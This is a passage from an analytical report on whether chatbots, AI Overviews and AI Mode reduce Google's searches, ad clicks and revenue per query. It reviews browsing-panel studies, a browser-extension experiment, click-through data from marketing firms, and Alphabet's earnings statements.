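Even if the figure is right, Google has not necessarily lost a fifth of its searches, because comparing volumes doesn't show how many of the questions people ask ChatGPT would otherwise have gone to Google.

### Studies that follow the same users

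Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing what people do before and after they start using a chatbot. Four studies have done this with browsing panels, whose members let a company record the web pages they visit. One is by Semrush, and the other three are academic papers: *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025), *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026). All four use data from American desktop computers.

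| Study | People followed | Comparison group | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | New ChatGPT users in early 2025, for 90 days before and after first use | People who never used ChatGPT | No fall in Google use |
| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 households that took up a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023 | Households that took one up later | Brief rise, then no clear change, then down 22% from week 20 |
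| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 people who took up a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, for 12 weeks before and after | People who took one up later | Brief rise, then a decline too uncertain to confirm |
| Shi and colleagues, take-up of ChatGPT | 1,008 households between October 2024 and July 2025 | Households that took it up later | Up 25% in the first four weeks, down 39% in weeks 20 to 30 |
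| Shi and colleagues, access to web search | 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account | 429 households that used Google's Gemini | No detectable change overall; down 36% among lighter searchers |

The academic studies of chatbot take-up compare earlier adopters with later ones. If one household starts using ChatGPT in March and another in October, researchers can use the second household's searches from March to September to estimate how the first's might have changed without ChatGPT. Both households eventually choose to use a chatbot, so they are probably more alike than a household that uses one and a household that never does.

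The studies disagree less than the table suggests. Padilla and colleagues found that searches began to decline only about 20 weeks after people started using a chatbot, perhaps because habits change slowly. Gholami and colleagues stopped measuring at 12 weeks and Semrush at 90 days, so neither could have detected a decline that late.

But timing doesn't fully explain why the two results differ. Shi and colleagues looked separately at households that started using ChatGPT on or after February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened its web search to people without an account. In weeks 4 to 19, these households were already making about 15 fewer searches a week, from a starting level of 34. Semrush followed people who started at around the same time and found no fall.

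The results may differ because the studies defined chatbot users and Google searches differently. Semrush followed people from their first use of ChatGPT, so its sample included people who tried it once and left. The academic studies required use in three consecutive weeks. Semrush also compared Google search sessions, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Beyond the "Search" Box*, and a person can start as many sessions as before but make fewer searches in each. The academic studies are therefore better evidence about people who use chatbots regularly.

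The size of the decline is much less certain than its direction. The 22% estimate could be anything from almost zero to 43%, and the 39% estimate anything from 13% to 65%. Households also choose when to start using ChatGPT, so the decline may have another cause. Someone who begins a course or a new job may start using ChatGPT and search more at the same time, then search less when the work gets easier. The jump in searches around the time households started using ChatGPT is consistent with this explanation. Padilla and colleagues reply that a hidden cause would have to leave searching unchanged for five months and then reduce it sharply, which seems unlikely. The quicker decline among the newer users of 2025 weakens that argument. Shi and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT use caused the decline they measured.

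In the second comparison, users did not choose when they gained web search. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI gave it to people who were already using ChatGPT without an account. On average, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo did not change detectably compared with those of Gemini users, although the margin of error was nearly four searches a week in either direction. Households that had made fewer than about 18 searches a week made 3.7 fewer a week, a drop of 36%. Heavier searchers showed no clear change.

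For every nine weeks, however, lighter searchers made about 34 fewer searches but had only one more recorded ChatGPT session. One conversation can hardly replace 34 searches. The panel captures few conversations by people without accounts, so it may have missed most of the increase in ChatGPT use. If it didn't, something else must have caused much of the fall in searches. In July 2026, *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) described what appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, which found a 9% overall fall, but the November version found no overall change.

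A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Search Engine Journal describes one with 1,100 Chrome users, but the researchers assigned them to versions of Google, including AI Mode, not to a chatbot.

Other evidence suggests that people use chatbots and search together. Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 308 American Chrome users in 2025. Among those who used chatbots, about 8% of browsing sessions included one, and most sessions included a search engine. In their larger panel, people made about 6.6 more searches in a week with one chatbot visit than in a week with none. But people use both more in weeks when they are online more, so this doesn't show that using chatbots leads to more searches. When the Chrome users switched from one tool to the other and did not switch back, 60% of the switches were from search to a chatbot. In those sessions, Google may have lost follow-up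 searches to the chatbot.

ChatGPT also sends some users to Google. The State of AI's *ChatGPT Sends 20% of Its Traffic Straight Back to Google* (2026) reports Semrush data in which Google's share of the visits that ChatGPT sends to other sites rose from 14% in late 2024 to 21.6% in February 2026. The article wrongly interprets this as one in five ChatGPT users going on to Google, when most ChatGPT conversations don't lead to a visit to another site. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of sessions led to a visit to an outside website other than a search engine.

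### Why searches per user can fall while the total grows

Even if regular chatbot users searched less, Google's total searches could still have risen, because these users were a small group when the studies took place. In the panel that Shi and colleagues used, the share of households visiting ChatGPT in a month peaked at about 8%. If those households had previously searched as much as everyone else and all cut their searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by only about 3%. New users or extra searches by the other 92% could easily have made up for that.

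Google loses more searches as more people adopt chatbots. As a hypothetical example, if half of all Google users cut their searches by a fifth over three years, Google would end up with 10% fewer searches than it otherwise would have. That would reduce its annual search growth by about 3.5 percentage points. If searches would otherwise have grown by 12% a year, Google would still report growth of about 8%.

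Counts of users are even less informative. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. This rules out a mass departure from Google but not a large fall in searches per person, since someone who went from 40 Google searches a week to 10 would still count as a user.

The four studies cover only desktop computers, but most searches take place on phones. The studies would exaggerate the loss if people use ChatGPT more for work, which they often do on a desktop. They would miss part of the loss if people now ask the ChatGPT app the quick questions they once typed into a phone browser. Cue's figure has a similar limitation, because it covers only one browser and excludes Google's app.

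Finally, Google and the researchers may count searches differently. Shi and colleagues counted every results page that loaded, including repeated loads of the same search, so a follow-up question in AI Mode would count only if it loaded a new page. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, its total can grow while an outside panel records fewer searches by the same people.

In the panel that Shi and colleagues followed, searches per household on Google, Bing and Yahoo declined from March to July 2025, while Pichai was telling investors that Google's queries were still growing. Some of the decline may have been seasonal, since people spend less time at their desks in summer. The panel also covered only American desktops, whereas Google's statement covered every country and device.

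The evidence best fits a mixture of the two accounts. People who use chatbots regularly probably make fewer Google searches after a few months, and this has slowed the growth of Google's total searches without reversing it. The size of that effect in 2026 is unknown because the panel data end in July 2025, before ChatGPT's most recent growth and most people's access to AI Mode.

### Which searches disappear

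The average household in the study by Padilla and colleagues made 33 searches a week before taking up a chatbot and about seven fewer a week afterward. If a fifth of searches carry ads, about seven of the original 33 did. Google could have lost almost none of its search ad revenue from that household or almost all of it, depending on how many of the lost searches carried ads.

Padilla and colleagues could read the text of most searches, so they could see which kinds fell. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by about a third, and long searches by 37%. Both kinds are typical of people who want an explanation, so advertisers have little reason to bid on them. Short searches also fell, by 29%. The paper reports no significant decline in searches consisting only of a website's name, but its estimate was a similar fall of 30%. People made less than one of these searches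 a week on average, so the sample was too small to distinguish that fall from zero.

The number of search ads that people saw did not fall significantly either. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring Google's revenue, and it suggests that the lost searches were mostly ones without ads. But the study's margins of error are wide enough that it could have missed a moderate fall.

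It also describes chatbots as they were in 2023, when almost none could search the web. A chatbot without web access could explain how a mortgage works but could not give today's rates. ChatGPT gained web search in late 2024, which made it a more realistic competitor for shopping questions. Shi and colleagues found that after the February 2025 change, visits from search engines to the websites of consumer brands fell by about 27%, and visits to online tools, such as calculators, fell by about 46%. They detected no change in visits to social media, presumably because a chatbot's answer can't replace watching a video or joining a discussion.

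The fall in visits to brand websites is the first sign in these studies that chatbots may be replacing the kind of searches advertisers pay for. The evidence is weak, because the estimate only just passes a lenient statistical test, and it is smaller and indistinguishable from zero when the researchers use another method.

Conversations about buying things still seem to have been rare in 2025. Gholami and colleagues classified what their 308 Chrome users asked chatbots. Two-thirds of the conversations sought information, mostly explanations, and nearly a third asked the chatbot to create something. Only 3.2% were transactional, meaning the user wanted to complete an action such as a purchase. At that share, about 80 million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would have been transactional. Even if each had replaced one of the roughly 2.7 billion daily searches on which Google shows ads,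 Google would have lost only about 3% of those searches. This estimate assumes that a small American sample represents users worldwide, and it leaves out shoppers who ask a chatbot for an explanation before they buy.

### Younger users

Young people account for a large part of ChatGPT's use. In a summary of *How People Use ChatGPT*, eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that nearly half of all messages came from users under 26. Surveys find smaller differences between age groups when they ask only whether people have ever used ChatGPT for search. Adobe, which sells marketing software, found that 77% of Generation Z respondents had done so, compared with 80% of Generation X and 74% of baby boomers. The high figure for baby boomers suggests that the respondents were keener on AI than the general public. Younger people stood out for starting their searches on ChatGPT, which 28% of Generation Z said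 they did.

Much of this use probably costs Google little revenue for now. About one message in ten involves tutoring, and Padilla and colleagues found that people visited education websites much less after they started using a chatbot, but few advertisers bid on homework questions. The risk to Google is that today's students will keep using chatbots when they start to buy insurance, book flights and take out loans, because searches on those topics are among its most valuable. No panel study has yet followed young users for long enough to test this. Alphabet, however, has said that AI Overviews increase searching most among younger people. Young people could be using both chatbots and Google more if they are asking more questions of every kind. Google's revenue would then depend on getting the questions that lead to a purchase.

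## How AI Overviews affect clicks on ads

When an AI Overview answers a question, the user may have no reason to click on anything. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to unpaid links, so Google loses search revenue only if people also click on fewer ads. Evidence from 2025 and early 2026 shows a large fall in unpaid clicks and no clear fall in ad clicks, but Overviews have since spread to many more of the searches that advertisers pay for.

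### A results page with an Overview

According to Google's help page for advertisers, *About ads and AI Overviews*, an Overview appears when Google's systems determine that AI can be especially helpful, typically for complex questions with no single right answer. Ads can appear above, below or within the Overview. Google sells the places above and below through its ordinary auctions in every market that has Overviews. It sells places within the Overview only in English and only in 12 countries, including the United States and India, and those ads must be relevant to both the query and the text of the Overview.

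Google gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The question mentions no product, but the Overview may suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google can then show an ad for pool vacuums. An Overview can therefore put an ad on a query that would otherwise have had none, which raises the share of queries that earn Google money. Google does not place ads within Overviews on sensitive subjects, including finance, healthcare and gambling. It therefore still depends on the ad slots above and below the Overview for finance queries, which have some of the most expensive clicks in search.

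Google's ads liaison confirmed in May 2025 that the same ad can't appear both within an Overview and outside it, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Advertisers can't choose to appear within Overviews, opt out of them or get separate figures for them. Without those figures, outsiders have to work out the effect on ad clicks by comparing pages that have Overviews with pages that don't.

Many Overviews appear on pages without ads. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American queries through Google in March and April 2026. Of the 7,583 results pages with an Overview, only 164, or about 2%, carried an ad. An ad appeared above the Overview on 39 of those pages, and none had an ad inside it. Half of all the queries, however, were about sport, where advertisers have little to bid for. The researchers also recorded ads only on pages with Overviews,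 so their data can't show, as they conclude, that Overviews add to Google's ad space rather than replace it.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for other pages.

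Since then, Google has also let users continue from the Overview into AI Mode. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

### The spread to commercial searches

AI Overviews appeared on 18% of the searches in Pew's panel in March 2025. In January and February 2026, they appeared on about 42% of searches in an experiment with American desktop users, close to the Similarweb and Semrush estimates for that July. Xu and colleagues found a rate of only 14% in the spring because they used trending topics, many of them just the name of a team or a celebrity. For queries phrased as questions, the rate was 65%.

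Until early 2026, Overviews appeared mainly on informational searches. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers about 49,000 queries that the marketing agency tracked for its clients in February. Overviews appeared on 36% of informational queries, 8% of "commercial" queries, where the user is comparing products, and 5% of "transactional" queries, where the user is ready to buy or book. Seer expected the transactional rate to stay below 10% through the third quarter, but warned that expanding Overviews into shopping and local results would have a far larger effect on Google's own revenue.

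Google seems to have made a push of this kind in the following months. Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reports Overviews on 88% of the commercial keywords it tracked, up from 46%. For keywords about reviews, the rate rose from 30% to 89% in 12 months, according to *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* (Rijo, 2026). The rate for brand-name searches changed even faster. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that it held near 27% for most of the month, jumped to 90.5% on September 27 and then stayed above 80%. *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (Southern, 2026) also reports Overviews on most of the brand names tracked.

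The timing was the same in Britain. *AI Overviews Climb. E-commerce Sites Now Exposed. (UK Data.)* (Paine, 2026) found Overviews on more than 80% of a million keywords tracked by the search-data firm Sistrix. For the outdoor equipment retailer Go Outdoors, a measure of how often its Google listings appeared alongside an Overview rose from 21.5% on August 31 to 87.4% on November 9. The change was less advanced in Germany, where the overall rate had only just passed 50%.

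Part of the apparent jump from 8% to 88% comes from different definitions. Seer classified queries by the other features Google showed on the page, so a query that brought up a shopping box counted as transactional and one that brought up a dictionary entry counted as informational. Semrush chose keywords by their wording. Some of the queries that Seer called informational contained words such as "price" or "buy", and 83% of those already had an Overview in February. But different definitions can't explain the rises that Semrush, DemandSphere and Sistrix each recorded, because each company kept its own method fixed.

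The keyword rates also overstate how many searches have an Overview. In a list of a million keywords, a phrase that ten people search for each month counts as much as one that a million people search for. So 80% of keywords could have an Overview while the share of searches with one is much lower.

### Clicks on unpaid links

Google dismissed Pew's findings, saying they rested on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. One weakness is that Pew's researchers repeated the March searches on April 10 and 11 to see which ones produced an Overview, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

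A more basic problem is that Overviews may appear mostly on queries that would have had few clicks anyway. In a later Pew paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined this by adjusting for the length of each query, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. After the adjustment, the odds of a click on a short query that wasn't a question were still roughly half as high when an Overview appeared. But the adjustment can't capture every relevant difference between queries. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower" and "how do I choose a mortgage" are both questions, but someone asking about the tower is unlikely to need a website. The researchers therefore don't claim that Overviews caused the difference in clicks.

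*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), a study by Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, compares click-through rates for the same keywords before and after Overviews existed. It covers 150,000 keywords that had an Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational keywords that did not. In December 2023, the top unpaid result had a click-through rate of 7.3% in the first group and 7.6% in the second. Two years later, the rates had fallen to 1.6% and 3.9%. The first group's rate was 58% lower than the 3.7% it would have been if it had fallen in proportion to the second's. In April 2025, Ahrefs had put the reduction at 34.5%.

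The two groups started with nearly the same click-through rate, so Google does not seem to have just picked keywords with few clicks for Overviews. But the 58% figure covers only the top result on desktop computers, and it is right only if click-through rates in both groups would have kept falling at the same pace without Overviews. Chatbots and Overviews answer the same questions well, so the people who still typed those questions into Google in 2025 may have been different from those who did in 2023. The click-through rate roughly halved even without Overviews, so something else was also reducing clicks.

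*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that avoids these problems. The 1,065 participants, all Americans who used Google on desktop computers, each installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed every Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in the two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

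On searches that triggered an Overview, showing it reduced unpaid clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, or by 38%. The share of searches without an unpaid click rose from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the extension was the only difference between them. The whole effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. In a later article based on revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

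### Clicks on ads

The same experiment is the best test of whether Overviews take clicks from ads. People made 0.02 ad clicks per search on pages with an Overview, and also 0.02 when the extension hid it. If Overviews reduced clicks on ads as strongly as clicks on unpaid links, hiding them should have raised the figure to about 0.03.

The experiment could have missed a smaller loss of ad clicks. It recorded about 29,000 searches that triggered an Overview, which at 0.02 ad clicks per search comes to only about 600 clicks. A 10% drop would have meant a few dozen fewer, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they measured this effect less precisely than the one on unpaid clicks. They also counted clicks, not what advertisers paid for them, and their data end in February 2026, before Overviews spread to shopping searches.

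Ads would plausibly lose fewer clicks, because most of them appeal to people who want to buy something. An AI Overview may satisfy someone who wants to know how a heat pump works, but a buyer still has to visit a seller.

Seer Interactive's 2026 update, which covered 297 million ad impressions (occasions on which an ad appeared), did not find the collapse in ad clicks that its earlier data had seemed to show. In an early comparison, Seer found that users clicked on 9.9% of the ads shown with an Overview and 21.3% of those shown without one. Its November 2025 study, reported by PPC Land, covered 1.1 million impressions and found that the paid click-through rate on informational queries with Overviews had fallen from 19.7% to 6.3% in little more than a year.

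| Click-through rate | January 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, queries with an Overview | 14.6% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| Ads, queries without | 26.0% | 17.6% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| Unpaid links, queries with an Overview | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Unpaid links, queries without | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

In February 2026, the click-through rate for ads was about a quarter lower on queries with an Overview, but most of that gap seems to reflect the kind of query rather than the Overview itself. Seer Interactive checked for Overviews once, in its latest snapshot of the results pages, and applied that label to all the earlier months. Overviews were much rarer at the start of 2025 (the first row), so many of the queries labeled as having one probably didn't have one yet. Ads on the labeled queries already had a much lower click-through rate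 than ads on other queries at that time.

The changes within each row are more informative. As Overviews spread, the click-through rate on unpaid links for these queries fell by more than half and then partly recovered, while the rate for ads rose slightly. This agrees with the experiment, although Seer's data come from 53 companies that may not be typical.

In December 2025, users clicked a company's ads 17.4% of the time when the AI Overview also cited that company, and 10.4% of the time when it did not. The citation may make people trust the ad, but well-known companies probably get both more citations and more clicks.

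A click-through rate can also miss a loss of revenue because it measures clicks per ad shown. Suppose an Overview pushes two of four ads so far down the page that users never scroll to them. The click-through rate on the ads that users see may hold steady or even rise while total ad clicks fall. No public data, including Seer's, show how many ads Google places on a given query before and after it adds an Overview. Semrush has found Overviews and ads appearing together more often, especially from September 2025 through the Christmas shopping season, with a dip in early 2026. This shows that Google puts Overviews on pages that earn money, but not how many ads remain on those pages.

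In February 2026, Search Engine Roundtable described data from the search consultant Aleyda Solis in which text and product ads took a growing share of all clicks on shopping queries. Some clicks may have moved from unpaid links to ads, but the ads' share also rises when unpaid clicks disappear. If 100 searches once led to 60 unpaid clicks and 10 ad clicks, and now lead to 40 and 10, the ads' share has risen from 14% to 20% although the number of ad clicks hasn't changed. The experiment fits this second explanation better, since hiding Overviews did not reduce ad clicks.

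### "Approximately the same rate"

Google says that AI Overviews don't reduce its revenue. On the July 2025 earnings call, Schindler said that Google was still monetizing them "at approximately the same rate". He did not give a figure or explain how Google had calculated the rate.

"Rate" most naturally means revenue per query, but it could also mean revenue from a whole group of queries. The two differ if Overviews lead people to search more, as Google says they do. Suppose 100 queries earned $4.00 before Overviews, and Overviews raise the number of queries to 110. If each query still earns 4 cents, the total rises to $4.40. If the total stays at $4.00, each query earns only about 3.6 cents.

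The experiment doesn't settle whether Overviews make people search more. People who saw Overviews made 98 searches on average in two weeks, and those who didn't made about 93. The margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so the result is compatible with both Google's claim of a 10% increase and no increase. Two weeks may also be too short for people to learn to ask Google new kinds of questions.

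Schindler also didn't say what he was comparing queries with Overviews to. Google could mean that a query earns as much with an Overview as it would have without one, which is what investors need to know. The experiment is consistent with that claim, to the extent that ad clicks indicate revenue. Google is unlikely to mean that queries with Overviews earn as much as other queries, because people in the experiment who saw Google as usual made 0.02 ad clicks per search when there was an Overview and 0.05 when there was none.

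These two figures also show that little revenue was at risk in early 2026. If 43% of searches had an Overview and produced 0.02 ad clicks each, while the other 57% produced 0.05, then pages with Overviews accounted for only about 23% of ad clicks. Even if Overviews had reduced ad clicks on those pages by 10%, Google would have lost about 2% of its total ad clicks. If Overviews now appear on queries that produce 80% of ad clicks, Google would lose 8% with the same reduction. The 80% is an assumption, but the autumn 2026 surveys suggest that the true share has risen a lot.

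AI Overviews may reduce clicks more on commercial queries. An Overview that compares five vacuum cleaners and recommends one gives shoppers some of the information they used to get by clicking on several ads, whereas an Overview about why a pool is green doesn't compete with any advertiser. Someone who once clicked on three ads before buying may now click on one. Advertisers might pay more for that click because the shopper is closer to a decision, and Google's revenue would depend on whether the higher price made up for the two lost clicks.

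No published results yet cover a full quarter in which Overviews were widespread on commercial queries. In the British data, the sharp rise began in September 2026, and the jump in brand-name searches came three days before the end of the quarter. If the timing was similar elsewhere, the latest expansion came too late to explain much of the third quarter's slower growth in paid clicks. Alphabet's fourth-quarter results will be the first real test, although Christmas shopping will make them harder to interpret.

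Google may eventually need to change how it defines an Overview's revenue. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) discusses Google's admission that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. Overviews are now a main route into AI Mode. If a shopper reads an Overview, continues into AI Mode and never clicks on an ad, Google could attribute the lost revenue to either product.

### Websites that lose visitors

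Google also earns money from ads on other companies' websites and apps, which Alphabet reports as "Google Network", separately from "Search and other". When an Overview keeps a reader from visiting a recipe site, the site shows fewer ads. If Google sells the site's ads, it earns less too. Xu and colleagues found ads on at least 51% of the pages that Overviews cited, though they did not check which company had sold them.

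AI Overviews appear to reduce visits to websites, but estimates of the loss vary widely. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages where Google had not yet introduced Overviews. Xu and colleagues cite a fall of about 15% from this study, but a later version of it gives about 5%. Wikipedia carries no ads, so these figures don't measure any effect on revenue. Xu and colleagues also cite a survey of premium publishers, whose visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down a median of 10% from a year earlier.

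According to Alphabet's annual reports, Google Network revenue fell from $32.8 billion in 2022 to $31.3 billion in 2023 and $30.4 billion in 2024. The number of ad impressions on the network has also fallen. The revenue decline began before Google launched Overviews in May 2024. Advertisers have been moving money to social media, streaming video and retailers' own websites, and people spend more of their time in apps that don't use Google's ads. Chatbots may also be taking readers from sites in the network. Overviews have probably added to the decline, but the totals don't show by how much.

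If Overviews removed a tenth of Network revenue, Google would lose about $3 billion a year, most of which it would have paid to the websites that show the ads. That is small compared with Search and other, which was earning about $250 billion a year by 2026.

The greater risk is that Google will have less to summarise. Overviews depend on pages that somebody pays to write, and a publisher that loses its readers may write fewer of them or refuse to let Google use them. Refusing can also lose the publisher clicks. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to find out how many clicks they had been sending it. The estimate was about a fifth, although the site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out.

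In December 2026, Google began showing all site owners their clicks from AI features. Google says half of the sites that appear in these features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of publishers and found that most did not have a higher rate in AI features. The new reports also leave out visits that a site lost because users got what they needed from the Overview.

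Google has started to pay some publishers for using their work. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that about 100 publishers each receive roughly 0.1% of their own ad revenue. A publisher that earns $10 million a year from ads would get about $10,000, while losing enough readers to reduce its ad revenue by 1% would cost it $100,000.

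## Why AI Mode and the Gemini app earn less per query

In October 2026, Google's Philipp Schindler told analysts that growth in search revenue had slowed to 12% partly because AI Mode queries earn less than ordinary searches. Google did not disclose how much less, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Schindler also blamed exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending. The spending changes affected only some industries, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the call.

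Schindler said that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning they come early in a purchase decision. Someone who asks what to look for in a first car is further from buying insurance than someone who types "car insurance quote". Clicks from early queries are worth less to an advertiser because fewer of them lead to a sale. The insurer that could pay up to $10 for a click when one in 40 clicks produced a customer could pay only $2 if one in 200 did.

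AI Mode could therefore earn less because of the questions people ask there or because of the way it answers them. A question about choosing a first car would earn little on an ordinary results page too, so Google loses little when someone asks it in AI Mode. But Google could lose several dollars if someone about to buy insurance gets a quote there without clicking an ad. Schindler did not say how much of the gap comes from each cause.

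He also said that most AI Mode queries are incremental. Such queries don't reduce revenue from ordinary search, even if they earn nothing.

### Fewer ads, fewer bids and fewer clicks

An ordinary results page has room for up to four text ads above the links, more below them, and often a row of product listings. In AI Mode, the answer takes up most of the screen, and Google has to fit ads into or around it. Users may never scroll down to an ad below a long answer.

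Showing one fewer ad can cost Google a large part of a query's revenue. Suppose one insurer pays $6.25 a click and another pays $8. If 5 in every 100 people click on the first insurer's ad and 2 click on the second's, Google earns $47.25 from those 100 searches. If there is room for only the first ad, it earns $31.25, about a third less, unless some people who would have clicked on the second ad click on the first instead.

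People ask longer questions in AI Mode, which makes it harder for Google to find an ad to show. About one in five also includes voice, images or documents, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An insurer that bids on "car insurance quote" can reach people who type those words. A parent might instead ask AI Mode whether to add a daughter who just passed her driving test to the family policy or insure her ten-year-old Honda separately. The parent is a good prospect, but an insurer that has told Google to match its keywords closely will not enter that auction.

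A missing bidder also lowers the price the others pay. The insurer in first place was paying $6.25 a click to beat a rival with an Ad Rank of 50. If the rival's keywords don't match the question, the first insurer only has to beat Google's minimum of 40, so its price falls to $5 and second place stays empty.

Long questions also have an advantage for Google. The parent has revealed the driver's age, the car and the choice the family is making, which could help Google pick an ad more likely to lead to a sale. An insurer should be willing to pay more for that click if its bidding tools can use the information.

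Google earns nothing from a well-matched ad if nobody clicks on it. As with AI Overviews, a comparison of vacuum cleaners in AI Mode can save a shopper from opening several retailers' ads. AI Mode can then answer further questions about noise or pet hair, and the shopper may go straight to a shop named in the answer. Unlike AI Mode, Overviews leave the rest of the results page in place, so the experiment that found no drop in ad clicks from Overviews is weak evidence about AI Mode.

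Google has also deliberately been slow to add ads. Pichai told investors that the company wants new AI features to work well for users before it tries to earn money from them (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

### Ad formats and their rollout

Google first put ads in AI Mode in May 2025 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). Nine months later it was still experimenting with simple placements, such as ads below the answer. In a newer format, someone who asks for a phone with a good camera and long battery life may see product listings marked "Sponsored" alongside the AI's own recommendations (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*).

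Another ad format, Direct Offers, lets a retailer show a special discount to a shopper in AI Mode who seems ready to buy. Alphabet presented it as a pilot in early 2026. The discount gives the shopper a reason to click even after the AI has answered the question. Highlighted Answers places sponsored entries in the answer itself, where users are more likely to see them than at the bottom of the page.

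On October 28, 2026, Google announced "multiturn ads", which appear when a user asks a follow-up question. Sood's example is a shopper who asks about laptops and then wants only models under $1,000. The follow-up is more valuable than the first question because it reveals the shopper's budget, but until then Google could not put an ad on it. If a conversation has four questions and only the first can carry an ad, the other three earn nothing.

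Multiturn ads are available only in the United States. They were live by November 6, when Barry Schwartz, editor of Search Engine Roundtable, saw them while testing AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*).

The same announcement extended AI Mode ads to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Google had previously sold them only in the United States, though AI Mode had reached more than 200 countries and territories a year earlier. *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total at 11 countries. Google plans to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of 2026. It did not name Japan or any member of the European Union, but it did not rule out adding other countries.

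Existing search and shopping campaigns enter AI Mode automatically, and advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode alone. Google therefore has many bidders from the first day in each new country. But advertisers who value AI Mode less than ordinary search have little way to reflect that except by lowering their bids for both.

Google says that in AI Mode's product lists, people click on sponsored items about as often as on unpaid ones. This doesn't show that the ads do as well as ads on an ordinary search page, because the two rates would still be similar if AI answers halved clicks on both kinds of item. Schwartz pointed out that the claim covers only product listings, which have pictures, and asked how text links were performing.

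Google is working on purchases that don't require clicking an ad. Its plans for Search include AI agents that book and buy things for the user, a shared shopping cart, and technical standards for payments by agents. An agent doesn't need to look at ads before it buys something, so Google would have to charge for the sale or for a place among the options the agent considers. Pichai expects revenue from these features to come later as well.

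### When an AI Mode query adds revenue

A simple calculation shows when AI Mode raises search revenue and when it lowers it. Let an ordinary search earn 1 unit and an AI Mode query earn *r* units. Let *d* be the fraction of AI Mode queries that replace an ordinary search. Each AI Mode query then brings in *r* and removes *d* on average, so it changes revenue by

**r − d**

Google gains if *r* is larger than *d*. AI Mode queries can therefore earn much less than ordinary searches and still add revenue, as long as few of them replace ordinary searches.

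If *d* is 0.4, four in ten AI Mode queries replace an ordinary search. Each AI Mode query then reduces revenue by 0.1 if it earns 0.3, or adds 0.1 if it earns 0.5. The table applies this to an invented search engine that starts with 100 ordinary searches and then handles 20 AI Mode queries, 8 of which replace ordinary searches. In the last column, the replaced searches were worth half as much as the average search.

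| | Before AI Mode | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3, replaced searches worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 100 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| AI Mode queries | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Revenue from ordinary searches | 100 | 92 | 92 | 96 |
| Revenue from AI Mode | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 98 | 102 | 102 |
| Average revenue per query | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Average revenue per query falls in all three cases, even though total revenue grows in two of them. A falling average is therefore not evidence that AI Mode is costing Google money.

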